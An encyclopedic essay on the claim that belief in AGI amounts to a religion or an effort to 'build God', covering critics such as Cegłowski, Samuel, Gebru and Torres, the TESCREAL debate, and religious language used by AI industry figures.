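# The claim that belief in AGI is a religion or an attempt to "build God"

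## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. The Week's *The god in the machine* describes a future technology "that can do almost anything a human can", and says that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and similar companies have devoted more than $1 trillion to it. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Some forecasters expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AI as able as its designers could take over the work of improving itself. The Singularity is their name for the point at which change then becomes too fast to foresee.

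AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The part of it that people compare to religion is the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Opponents call people who expect catastrophe "doomers"; "accelerationists" want companies to build AI faster. Critics of both groups say that each has an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history or of the world. The best known of these critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the journalist Sigal Samuel. They describe a secular religion, a movement that plays the role of a religion but has no supernatural god. Others made the comparison before them, and the people who make it do not all mean the same thing.

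### Five claims under one heading

Someone who calls belief in AGI a religion may be claiming any of the following:

1. The beliefs resemble religious ones.
2. The beliefs descend historically from religious ones.
3. People hold the beliefs because they meet religious needs, such as comfort in the face of death.
4. The beliefs are therefore false, or irrational to hold.
5. The AI companies are trying to build a god.

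Resemblance to religion is the easiest part of the claim to show. *The AI Apocalypse* (Ruby Thelot, 2026) finds six stages in most prophecies of the end and matches each to writing about AI. The corrupt present is the imperfect human body, and the prophecy is technologists' prediction that people will escape it. The tribulation is job loss and social upheaval. Humanity's survival is then at stake because a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone. The rescue from above comes when researchers solve the "alignment" problem by making the superintelligence pursue the aims people intend, and the utopia is the abundance that follows.

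Showing that belief in AGI descends from religion takes more evidence than a resemblance, since two stories can have the same shape without either coming from the other. A historian would have to show who read what. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first printed in The Economist in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell proposes a different origin. He treats both AI camps as accidental by-products of science fiction and traces them to a 1993 essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge. The two accounts could both be right, because science fiction has religious sources of its own. The claim about needs is psychological, and may be true of some believers but not others.

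Facts about the people who believe in AGI do not settle whether their beliefs are false, because those beliefs are about machines. Even if the alchemists were mystics, as they are popularly pictured, and their hope of turning base metal into gold had religious roots and consoled them, base metal can still become gold. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski points out in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, that physicists have achieved this, although the gold is radioactive. The alchemists were right that transmutation was possible, but they did not have good grounds for believing it. They had built their system around mercury, which was a false lead, and their instruments were too crude for the discoveries they needed. Showing that a belief is false and showing that it is irrational therefore require separate arguments.

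The claim that AI companies are trying to build a god is a separate claim about intentions. A company could try to build a god and fail, or build a superintelligence without thinking of it as a god. Avital Balwit (2026), in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, reports that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties, and that nobody she has met means it literally or believes the product would be supernatural. Balwit is chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, so she is well placed to know but also has an interest in the answer. People may also joke about an ambition they would not state outright. Her testimony still counts against the claim if "god" means something supernatural. But if the word means something with vastly more power and knowledge than any human, a company that openly pursues superintelligence has come close to admitting that it is trying to build one.

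### What counts as a religion

Scholars have defined religion in two main ways. A substantive definition is based on what people believe. The classic example is Edward Tylor's minimum definition of 1871, "the belief in spiritual beings", and later versions refer to gods or the supernatural. A functional definition is based on what a movement does for its members, such as binding them into a community, telling them how to live and giving them something to hope for. Émile Durkheim, writing in 1912, emphasized beliefs and practices that unite people into a single moral community.

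On a substantive definition, belief in AGI is not a religion, and it rests on an assumption that some religious people reject. Cegłowski says that one premise behind the fear of superintelligence is that the mind arises from ordinary physics. He adds that very religious people might reject this premise because they think a brain can't exist without a soul.

If religion is defined by what it does for people, belief in AGI is a religion in some circles. In an interview for the Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Brennan compares the hostility between neighbouring camps to that between different kinds of Lutheran. These people get friends, enemies and a sense of mission from their views about AI. An investor who expects AGI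 because of this year's sales figures holds much the same belief but gets none of these things from it. A functional definition can therefore classify groups of people as religious, but not the proposition that AGI is coming. Cegłowski likens the promise of saving all future humanity to what he used to hear under communism, which many functional definitions would also count as a religion. Calling a movement a religion is less informative when the definition is that broad.

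Specialists do not expect to settle the matter. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge companion to religion and AI, Beth Singler and Watts argue that "religion" and "AI" are both hard to define because their meanings change with time and culture. They add that the "religion" in early arguments about AI was specifically Western Protestant Christianity. A resemblance between belief in AGI and the Book of Revelation therefore shows only a likeness to one tradition's account of the end of the world, and many religions have no such book.

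### From idolatry to "Religion 2.0"

Singler and Watts have collected uses of religious language in AI disputes going back to 1964. In that year Anatol Rapoport wrote that the only defensible ground left to people who deny that machines can think was a "non-rational (i.e., religious) commitment against idolatry". In 1969 the philosopher Peter Geach called belief in machine intelligence idolatrous. Guy Robinson, writing in the journal Mind in 1972, was unsure whether Geach had meant this as analysis or as "name calling". A report on a 1971 workshop divided the field into True Believers and Infidels, and invented an Agnostic to argue with them. In 1980 Douglas Hofstadter wrote a reply calling it a "religious diatribe against AI" when John Searle presented the Chinese Room, a thought experiment against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding. In the same reply, Hofstadter admitted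 to finding "the ultimate religion" in reductionism.

Believers and deniers thus called each other religious for sixteen years, though the label did not show which of them was right. The habit persisted. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, other AI technologists mocked him. Singler and Watts observed that the mockery seemed to grow once his religious history came out, although that history had no bearing on whether LaMDA was sentient.

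Forecasts of the Singularity had meanwhile given critics more to criticize. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, and that ordinary human history would then end. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil put the turning point at 2045 and promised immortality. One critic called this "the Rapture of the Nerds", a phrase Farrell repeats, after the belief of many evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the end of the world. The gibe literally means only that the two beliefs are similar, but people who repeat it usually hope the listener will infer more.

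Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the same similarity in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article in the Journal of the American Academy of Religion. He compared popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found that both describe a flawed world giving way to a perfect one. Thelot quotes Geraci's phrase for the robotic version, a "fantastic paradise". Geraci's evidence came from popular books of prediction, so his findings may not apply to engineers in a laboratory or to people who dread superintelligence.

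Cegłowski criticised people who fear AGI. His talk, given in Zagreb in October 2016 and subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", was aimed at the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He opened with an example of a reasonable fear of apocalypse. In 1945 American physicists asked whether the first atomic test might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They analysed the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood the physics. Cegłowski thought the study of the mind was nowhere near that stage and was about as advanced as alchemy in the seventeenth century.

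He then reduced the case for alarm to six premises:

- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter.
- Minds far smarter than human ones are possible.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An electronic mind would work at the speed of electronics.
- Whatever its goals, such a mind would want to improve itself.

Anyone who grants all six should expect a machine that reaches the human level to leave it behind very quickly.

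Cegłowski replied in two ways. The first, which he called the inside view, considers the argument on its merits. He objected that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximised, and that great intelligence does not guarantee control. Stephen Hawking, for example, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Cegłowski also argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, which makes a single-minded machine unlikely, and that the AI of 2016 worked because developers fed enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left no obvious part for a machine to keep rewriting. The second, the outside view, ignores the merits and considers the people who make the argument. Cegłowski said that if people in robes come to the door with an irrefutable proof that a UFO is on its way, everything in one's experience still suggests that they are a cult.

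Cegłowski's comparison with religion falls under the outside view. Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he said that believers in superintelligence do not start from God but imagine themselves building "an entity that is functionally identical with God", which will be either benevolent or the Devil. He noted their urgency and requests for money, and counted four routes to immortality. He also said the arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts. He was therefore claiming both that the belief resembles religion and that it meets a religious need. He offered this cultural evidence as a reason to hesitate, and based his case that the belief is false on his arguments about the cat and neural networks.

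The talk's doubt about self-improvement looks weaker than it did in 2016. Kathleen Stock's *The cult of AI armageddon* (2026) relates that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company's models were on the verge of "recursive self-improvement". Events cannot weaken the outside view in the same way, because it judges believers by appearances, such as their robes, which look the same whether or not the UFO is coming. It keeps some force because most people who have announced a UFO have been wrong. Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, also dealt with the core argument separately from the question of how such discussions should go. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again in June 2026.

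### The charge in 2026

Accelerationists had taken up the accusation well before then. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay in which, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he called the development of AI a "moral obligation". According to Farrell, he also complained that an AI-risk "cult" was holding back a splendid future. Farrell made the same accusation against Andreessen, whose October 2023 manifesto contains the words "we believe" 113 times and lists patron saints. Farrell called it a Nicene creed for the cult of progress.

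The word became more serious in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old, who faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. The Associated Press called him an "AI doomer" in the headline of its report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). RNS found that he had cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, as an influence. It also found that the suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that those who proselytise for an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

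This is an accusation of incitement, and it would need evidence that leading figures urged or excused violence. RNS reports that AI-safety proponents overwhelmingly denounced the attack, and that Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen does have a smaller point, which is that someone who sincerely thinks a company is about to kill everyone has a motive for violence that most critics of companies lack. But that motive doesn't depend on whether the belief is religious or whether it is true.

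Other writers made the comparison in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Stock, a columnist for UnHerd, described a growing suspicion that the worry about misaligned AI is a "psyop". She linked it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and which she says permits the occasional lie for the greater good. Her evidence is largely about money, such as the millions that Anthropic received from wealthy supporters of the movement. The labels "cult" and "psyop" are hard to reconcile, however, because members of a cult believe what they preach and people running a psyop do not. Coxon himself said that executives voiced their fears in private and toned them down for the press, in a statement that Rebecca Solnit quotes at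 length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026). Solnit applied the religious language to the industry itself, describing "worshippers of machines" as the enemies of human beings, and likened Coxon's warning to someone pulling a fire alarm.

In October the Catholic magazine *Crisis* published Eric Sammons's *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (2026). The article uses the acronym that Gebru and Torres coined for a group of futurist movements, and presents those movements as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". A Catholic magazine is unlikely to use "religion" as an insult, so the criticism is probably in the word "ape". This is closer to Geach's idolatry than to Cegłowski's complaint, because Sammons objects to having the wrong god, while Cegłowski objected to having one at all.

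Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, came to the comparison in November while listening to an interview in which Elon Musk predicted that money will not matter in 2036. Kahn first considered this as an economic claim, then decided it was an eschatological vision, like the lion lying down with the lamb. He also saw no particular reason to think that AI would abolish money by then, and only this point bears on whether Musk is right. The prediction may well be a vision too, but it can be checked in 2036.

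## The case that AGI belief is a religion

### Samuel's article

Sigal Samuel, a former religion editor of The Atlantic, published "Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged" in Vox on 7 September 2023. She asked readers to imagine being promised that within ten years they would stop ageing, have perfect knowledge and live in the heavens. She argued that technologists now preach this promise, which sounds like a sermon. Preaching Today's *AI's Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged* quotes her parallels at length. Technologists propose to escape death by uploading minds to computers. They describe AI as a judge that can work out with mathematical certainty what is best. They also expect AGI to bring salvation if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. Samuel wrote that most of the people building it don't recognise that they are recycling religious ideas.

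The parallel with immortality is close, because living for ever in the cloud amounts to eternal life. The parallel with judgement is weaker, because a machine that finds the best policy only ranks options and does not decide what people deserve, as God does at the Last Judgement.

Samuel offered historical support for calling the ideas "recycled". According to Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), she argued that medieval Catholics valued invention because people who make things reflect a God who is also a maker. Gorcenski's *Making God* quotes David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* on an older Christian view, the Augustinian one, in which technology "had nothing whatsoever to do with transcendence". Samuel then turned to the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who accepted Darwin and made evolution part of God's plan. He expected humans to merge with machines, intelligence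 to explode and human consciousness to join the divine at what he called the omega point.

Teilhard is the most useful figure in this history because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, is known to have read him. The two were close friends, and an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website says Huxley expanded on many of the priest's ideas in his own writings. This is evidence that Teilhard influenced transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, but it does not show that he influenced engineers at AI companies.

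Some Christians deny that transhumanism descends from Christianity. Mind Matters quotes Wesley J. Smith, who holds that the two contradict each other because transhumanists think people can achieve immortality for themselves, while Christians receive salvation through the mercy of a loving God. Smith is right that the doctrines conflict, but this does not refute Samuel's history, since a movement can contradict the religion it came from, as Protestantism does Catholicism.

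Samuel reduced the beliefs to three steps: life as we know it may soon be over, so we need to bet on something that can save us, and because the stakes are so high, we should put everything on that bet. The last step is odd because high stakes are usually a reason to hedge. It fits a company that warns of catastrophe and races ahead anyway, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also believes time is short and wants the research shut down.

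Her article also included a warning from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies the ethics of military AI. Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?* reproduces it: "if something is sacred it's worth doing the worst things for." Schwarz's warning is about how people act, so it would matter even if every forecast about AGI were correct.

### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

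Samuel was writing mainly about the ideas. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres describe a movement with members and money. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL during work with Gebru that began in late 2022, because the longer names were making their drafts unreadable. It stands for seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism, which Torres regards as the core of the rest.
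- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which Max More founded and which flourished in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel gave it, in which humans merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
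- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

The links between these circles and the AI companies are the most solid part of the case. Torres (2026), in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, notes that Goertzel got the term "AGI" from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind win early funding from Thiel. RNS reports that Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, as did its early backers. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, is married to the company's president and joined the staff in 2025.

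A good history of these companies has to include these people. Torres goes further and claims that an exhaustive explanation of the race to superintelligence has to mention all seven ideologies. That test is easier to meet than it sounds, because an exhaustive explanation includes every factor. It would also have to mention shareholders, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are after profit. Believers may have started a race that investors now keep going for ordinary commercial reasons.

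In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres calls AGI belief "a 'religion' for atheists" and compares it with Christianity. Heaven becomes a paradise that people build in this world. Technology provides eternal life, and people who die too early can hope for resurrection by having a company called Alcor freeze their bodies until someone knows how to revive them. If God does not exist, people can create him as an all-knowing AGI, though they will have made a demon if the work goes wrong.

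Cryonics is the best item on the list because it involves behaviour as well as metaphor. Nick Bostrom is an Alcor customer, and Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, which proposes to use a fatal procedure to preserve brains for later uploading. But people who make these arrangements are relying on a surgical procedure and a guess about future medicine, and the arrangements don't require prayer or worship.

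### How much of the paper is about religion

Religion is a minor theme of Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in *First Monday*, subtitled "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four properties that Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share: descent from eugenics, an eschatology, discriminatory attitudes, and influence in the technology industry. Only the eschatology concerns religion. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, introduces the paper on a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which is about eugenics and does not mention religion.

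The eugenics argument is also about intellectual ancestry. Followers of Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. Supporters of a second wave in the 1990s hoped to use genetic engineering to make improvements within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres count the TESCREAL movements as its leading example. Huxley, Teilhard's friend, also belongs to this lineage, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

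The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) quotes Galton's hope, from 1904, that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He meant that science should take over religion's role and guide people in matters of statecraft and sex. This gives critics a better argument than a list of resemblances because a founder explicitly asked for a secular religion, though he did so 120 years ago and on behalf of eugenics, not AGI.

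The paper's practical conclusion does not depend on this history. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" and stop pursuing machines that do everything. They argue that testers need to know what a product is for before they can design a safety test, and that a system meant for every purpose has no specification to test against. They add that the datasets used to train these systems are too big for developers to document properly, and that companies escape blame for present harms by presenting themselves as guardians against future ones. An engineer could accept or reject the point about testing without an opinion on Galton, the Book of Revelation, or whether AGI's supporters are devout.

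A discussion in The Immanent Frame (2026) makes a religious version of the complaint about blame, describing the "mythic projection of a coming robot God" as a distraction from the consolidation of corporate power. That may be true, but AGI could still be an important topic.

### What the believers might do

Torres puts Schwarz's warning in numbers, using a calculation by Bostrom. Longtermists count people who might live in the far future. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the future will hold 10^52 digital lives, the expected number is 10^50. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom gave a lower figure, a hundred billion times the value of a billion human lives, or 10^20 lives. Torres asks what someone who believes this could rule out doing.

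In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan points out that philosophers in these movements treat bets on minuscule probabilities as paradoxes and look for ways out of them. People who worry about AI generally expect AGI well before 2100. Brennan says that no significant number of people have rebuilt their lives around AGI while believing that the chance of its arrival in the next two centuries is one in a billion. Someone who sees a serious risk that everyone will die within thirty years has reason to be alarmed without considering digital descendants. That person disagrees with Torres about the facts of AI.

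Yudkowsky is a harder case. He has supported an international treaty that would allow military strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which somebody would have to enforce. This is a fair answer to the charge that Yudkowsky is uniquely reckless, but it does not quite address the reason he gave. When someone asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Governments do not usually defend deterrence in those terms, and Torres is right that Yudkowsky's reasoning here rests partly on the far future.

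### Ritual, community and power

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, considers what believers do as well as what they think. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds rituals and moral codes around AI, along with digital deities and threats of damnation. He trained to serve atheists and agnostics much as a minister serves a congregation. His teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, liked to say that there is no God but that he had never said "there wouldn't be one in the future". Epstein therefore doesn't find a religion without a god strange, and his use of the word "religion" does not imply that the beliefs are false. He worries about this religion's influence, which he told RNS is greater than that of most of the world's religions. He also said that each AI sect is confident enough in its view to justify "almost anything".

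Samuel had listed the religious features of effective altruism in more detail. In excerpts from her Vox piece selected by AutoTL;DR, a bot that condenses news articles, she says that the movement has prophet-leaders, canonical texts, holidays and rituals, and that it promotes tithing and favours asceticism. This is a persuasive description of a community but weaker evidence about AGI, because much of the giving has nothing to do with machines. Brennan mentions people who donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets, and these donors would still be tithing if AGI turned out to be impossible.

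Nathalie Maréchal, who directs policy at an institute for the internet and democracy at Northeastern University, thinks the beliefs have spread beyond the community that invented them. Her essay of 17 September, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), begins with SpaceX, which went public in June and now has a market value above $2 trillion. She writes that a large part of its pitch to investors was the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. She argues that policymakers now treat the conclusions of an "AI cult" as settled fact, above all the idea that AI will transform everything and that the rest of us can only adapt. But they find the premises, such as uploaded minds and a successor species, too bizarre to discuss in polite company. She admits that until 2025 she also thought these ideas were not worth her time.

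If she is right, officials have accepted a doctrine's conclusions without examining its reasons, which would be a serious failure whatever the doctrine's origins. Her best evidence concerns Elon Musk, who holds some of these beliefs and has enormous power. It is harder to show that the beliefs explain what officials do. A minister can conclude that AI will transform the economy by observing its economic effects, and most ministers have probably never heard of cosmism. The doctrine's advice that people can only adapt does deserve her suspicion, because a technology's power does not show that governments may not regulate it.

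### Why people believe

The claim that AGI meets a religious need rests largely on personal testimony. The most striking comes from Torres, who grew up evangelical, left the faith and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s Torres wrote alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. Torres now identifies as an "ardent apostate".

The Kurzweil Library's *God in the Machine* carries a Guardian essay whose writer took a similar path. At Bible school the writer had studied a theology that divides history into stages of revelation. Within months of finding Kurzweil's book, the writer was immersed in transhumanism and wondered whether technology might be how humanity would gain the immortality that Christians expect. Transhumanism seems to have appealed as much because it continued the old faith as because it filled the gap left by losing it.

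Robert Geraci, the scholar of "Apocalyptic AI", told the Associated Press that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", and that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have pushed aside the usual approaches to transcendence (Value the Markets carried the story as *AI Apocalypse?*). But people who think AGI is nonsense are presumably just as religious by nature, so human nature alone can't explain why others believe in it.

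Torres and the Guardian writer can speak to their own motives, but they are a poor sample of believers in general, since people who came to AGI through a computer science degree have less reason to write a memoir about it. A survey showing that most effective altruists have no religion would be weak evidence for Torres's theory, because the same result would be likely if the movement recruits from secular universities and technology firms. A better test would be to compare people who expect AGI with colleagues of the same age and profession who don't, and see whether more of the believers had lost a faith. Without that comparison, the claim that AGI fills a religion-shaped hole is plausible for some believers, but extending it to the rest is a guess.

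Brennan doubts there would be anything wrong with the motive anyway. Atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make one.

### Whether the bundle holds together

Brennan also concedes that the acronym can help people outside Silicon Valley see what people inside it have in common. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, but both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared faith in voting and free speech would be obvious to an outsider such as a medieval peasant.

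The complaint is that Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a conversation for a creed that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without wanting to become posthuman. Even Andreessen and Yudkowsky may agree less than they seem to. Brennan told RNS that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or dismantle the asteroid belt to house immortals.

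Other critics object to the historical account. The philosopher Seth Lazar told RNS that the concept is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes suggested in an article that it amounts to a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that Sennesh and Hughes wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. Torres adds that the acronym is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced a worldview. The documented links are enough to refute the charge of conspiracy theory, since the people concerned worked together openly. But they do not refute Lazar's objection, because a true account of one strand can still leave out the others.

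Torres replies most fully in the 2026 article on scepticism about the acronym, arguing that a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species. These might be AIs that replace us or radically altered versions of ourselves. Torres says that Gebru may see the matter differently and that some effective altruists fail this test.

The test answers the complaint about lumping, but it leaves out anyone who expects or fears AGI without wanting posthumans. A critic who adopts it can therefore no longer say that belief in AGI is a religion, only that a hope about what should come after AGI is one. A reader who commented on the article objected that English already has a word for people who want to create posthumans, "transhumanist". Torres also asserts, without having counted, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist.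 Another commenter, who had not counted either, guessed that the true figure was 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and under 20 per cent of technology workers.

Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the accelerationists, are the hardest pair to fit into the same bundle. Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and, in Torres's account, does not mind if it replaces us. Yudkowsky wants to halt the work until researchers have solved alignment, and then to build it. Torres calls the gap between them the "narcissism of small differences" and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get "god-like things" that care about each other. The quotation is good evidence that Yudkowsky meets the test for membership in the bundle.

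It is weaker evidence that he wants people to die. Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". They disagree partly about what counts as dying. If an uploaded copy with someone's memories and personality is still that person, nobody has died in a world where everybody has uploaded. Torres thinks that world would have no humans. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) makes this point against Samuel, who had written in Vox about "successionists", people who would hand the world to AI even if humanity went extinct. Torres argues that most TESCREALists also want posthumans to take over from our species, provided that the posthumans are continuations of themselves, so the label wrongly exempts them from criticism.

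Torres imagines a map of ideologies six feet wide, with Yudkowsky and Verdon at almost the same spot and Torres and Gebru more than five feet away. This is a fair map of their hopes for the distant future. A legislator deciding whether companies may keep building these systems would need a map of views on that question, which would put Torres, who wants a moratorium, next to Yudkowsky.

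## What AI company leaders have said about gods and magic

Torres and Samuel argue mainly from ideas and their history. Journalists often use simpler evidence, quoting people who build AI on gods, angels, demons and magic. Most of the quotes are genuine, but some read very differently in context.

### "Magic intelligence in the sky"

Sam Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI has "one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". He said that people saw OpenAI as a research lab, a partnership with Microsoft, ChatGPT and now a store, but that these weren't really its products, only channels into that single product. OpenAI had announced the store, called the GPT Store, a week before the interview, along with custom versions of ChatGPT. Today in the Markets' *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'* reprints the interview, which SiliconANGLE's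 *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) dates to 13 November 2023.

Samuel's article had appeared two months earlier, so she could not have used the phrase as evidence. She wrote that Altman and Elon Musk mostly put their ideas in secular language. Other writers later cited the phrase in support of the claim. The Associated Press surveyed the industry's religious language in an August 2025 story, which the National Catholic Reporter republished. The story quoted "magic intelligence in the sky" but left out the surrounding remarks about the store and the channels.

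A reader could take Altman's statement of his company's purpose as a creed, since an intelligence in the sky is a fair description of God, but what he said next sounds more like an engineer describing an unsolved problem. He said that his models were like a Newton who reads textbooks and never invents calculus, and that the field still lacked the idea that would let a machine produce new knowledge. A believer might say something similar of a god who has not yet arrived.

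The remark may also have been lighthearted. "In the sky" probably plays on "the cloud", the usual name for the remote computers that run ChatGPT. In the same interview, Altman said that "the magic of capitalism" was bringing competitors to the chipmaker Nvidia, so his use of "magic" need not imply religious belief.

The rest of the conversation best supports a third reading, that the phrase was sales talk. OpenAI was losing money, and Altman hoped to raise "a lot more over time" from Microsoft and other investors. Scattered products are easier to fund if they all lead to one enormous product. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* linked the phrase to OpenAI's need for money at the time, remarking that magic is unfortunately expensive. Robert Geraci, who has studied this language since the early 2000s, told the AP that the fantasy made little money twenty years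 ago, but that Altman now has a financial incentive to say AGI is close.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) turns this suspicion into a theory. It defines "deep hype" as promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, which keeps investment coming for longer than ordinary hype would. Altman's phrase fits this definition well. His promise in the same interview of agents that would execute code, make payments and send emails fits it badly, because companies now sell agents that do all of these. The theory also doesn't show that he was insincere, since people who sell a thing often believe in it.

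A later, less well-sourced remark dates from 2024, when Altman reportedly told developers in London that he prayed "to be on God's side" and that working on these models felt like "being on the side of the angels". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman feels like he's "on the side of the angels"* attributes the words to one engineer who described the event. The first phrase echoes a saying often credited to Abraham Lincoln, and the second is a common English idiom for being in the right. Altman was claiming moral approval for his work, as politicians often do in the same words.

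### A church for a machine

Anthony Levandowski meant the idea of building a god literally. He was working on Google's self-driving cars in 2015 when he set up Way of the Future, a church that first came to public attention in 2017. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* calls it the first AI-based church to register under American law. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a Catholic convention in Stuttgart, Wendland (2022) says the plan was for skilled people to build their own deity as an AI and worship it, while making clear to it that they had created it and expected something in return.

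Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) cites state and federal records showing that the church dissolved at the end of 2020. Wendland adds that it gave away its remaining money. Levandowski announced a revival in late 2023. He said that engineers were creating things that could see and know everything, and perhaps guide people "in a way that normally you would call God", according to CathNews NZ's *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023). He also wanted to give more people a say in how society uses AI. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) cites a report that the new version had already drawn a "couple thousand" people.

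At least one person in the technology industry, Levandowski, meant "building God" literally. His example is weak evidence about the companies now racing towards AGI, because he did not run one of them and worked on driverless vehicles.

### Religious promises by scientific means

Ben Goertzel is a better example of an AGI developer with openly religious aims. His book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) includes ten "convictions", written largely by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco. According to them, future science will fulfil "most of the promises of religions" and eventually resurrect the dead by copying them into the future. Goertzel chose to include them in a book about his own philosophy, so they were not an offhand remark or a pitch to investors. However, the convictions require all this to be done by scientific means, and Goertzel's projects are much smaller than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

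Ray Kurzweil went further when an AP reporter asked him whether AI was his religion. He eventually answered "Yes", and explained that his expectations about technology affect his attitude to being alive and to what he does. That is a religion in the functional sense, though he was responding to the reporter's question, and the AP's article says he "conceded" the point.

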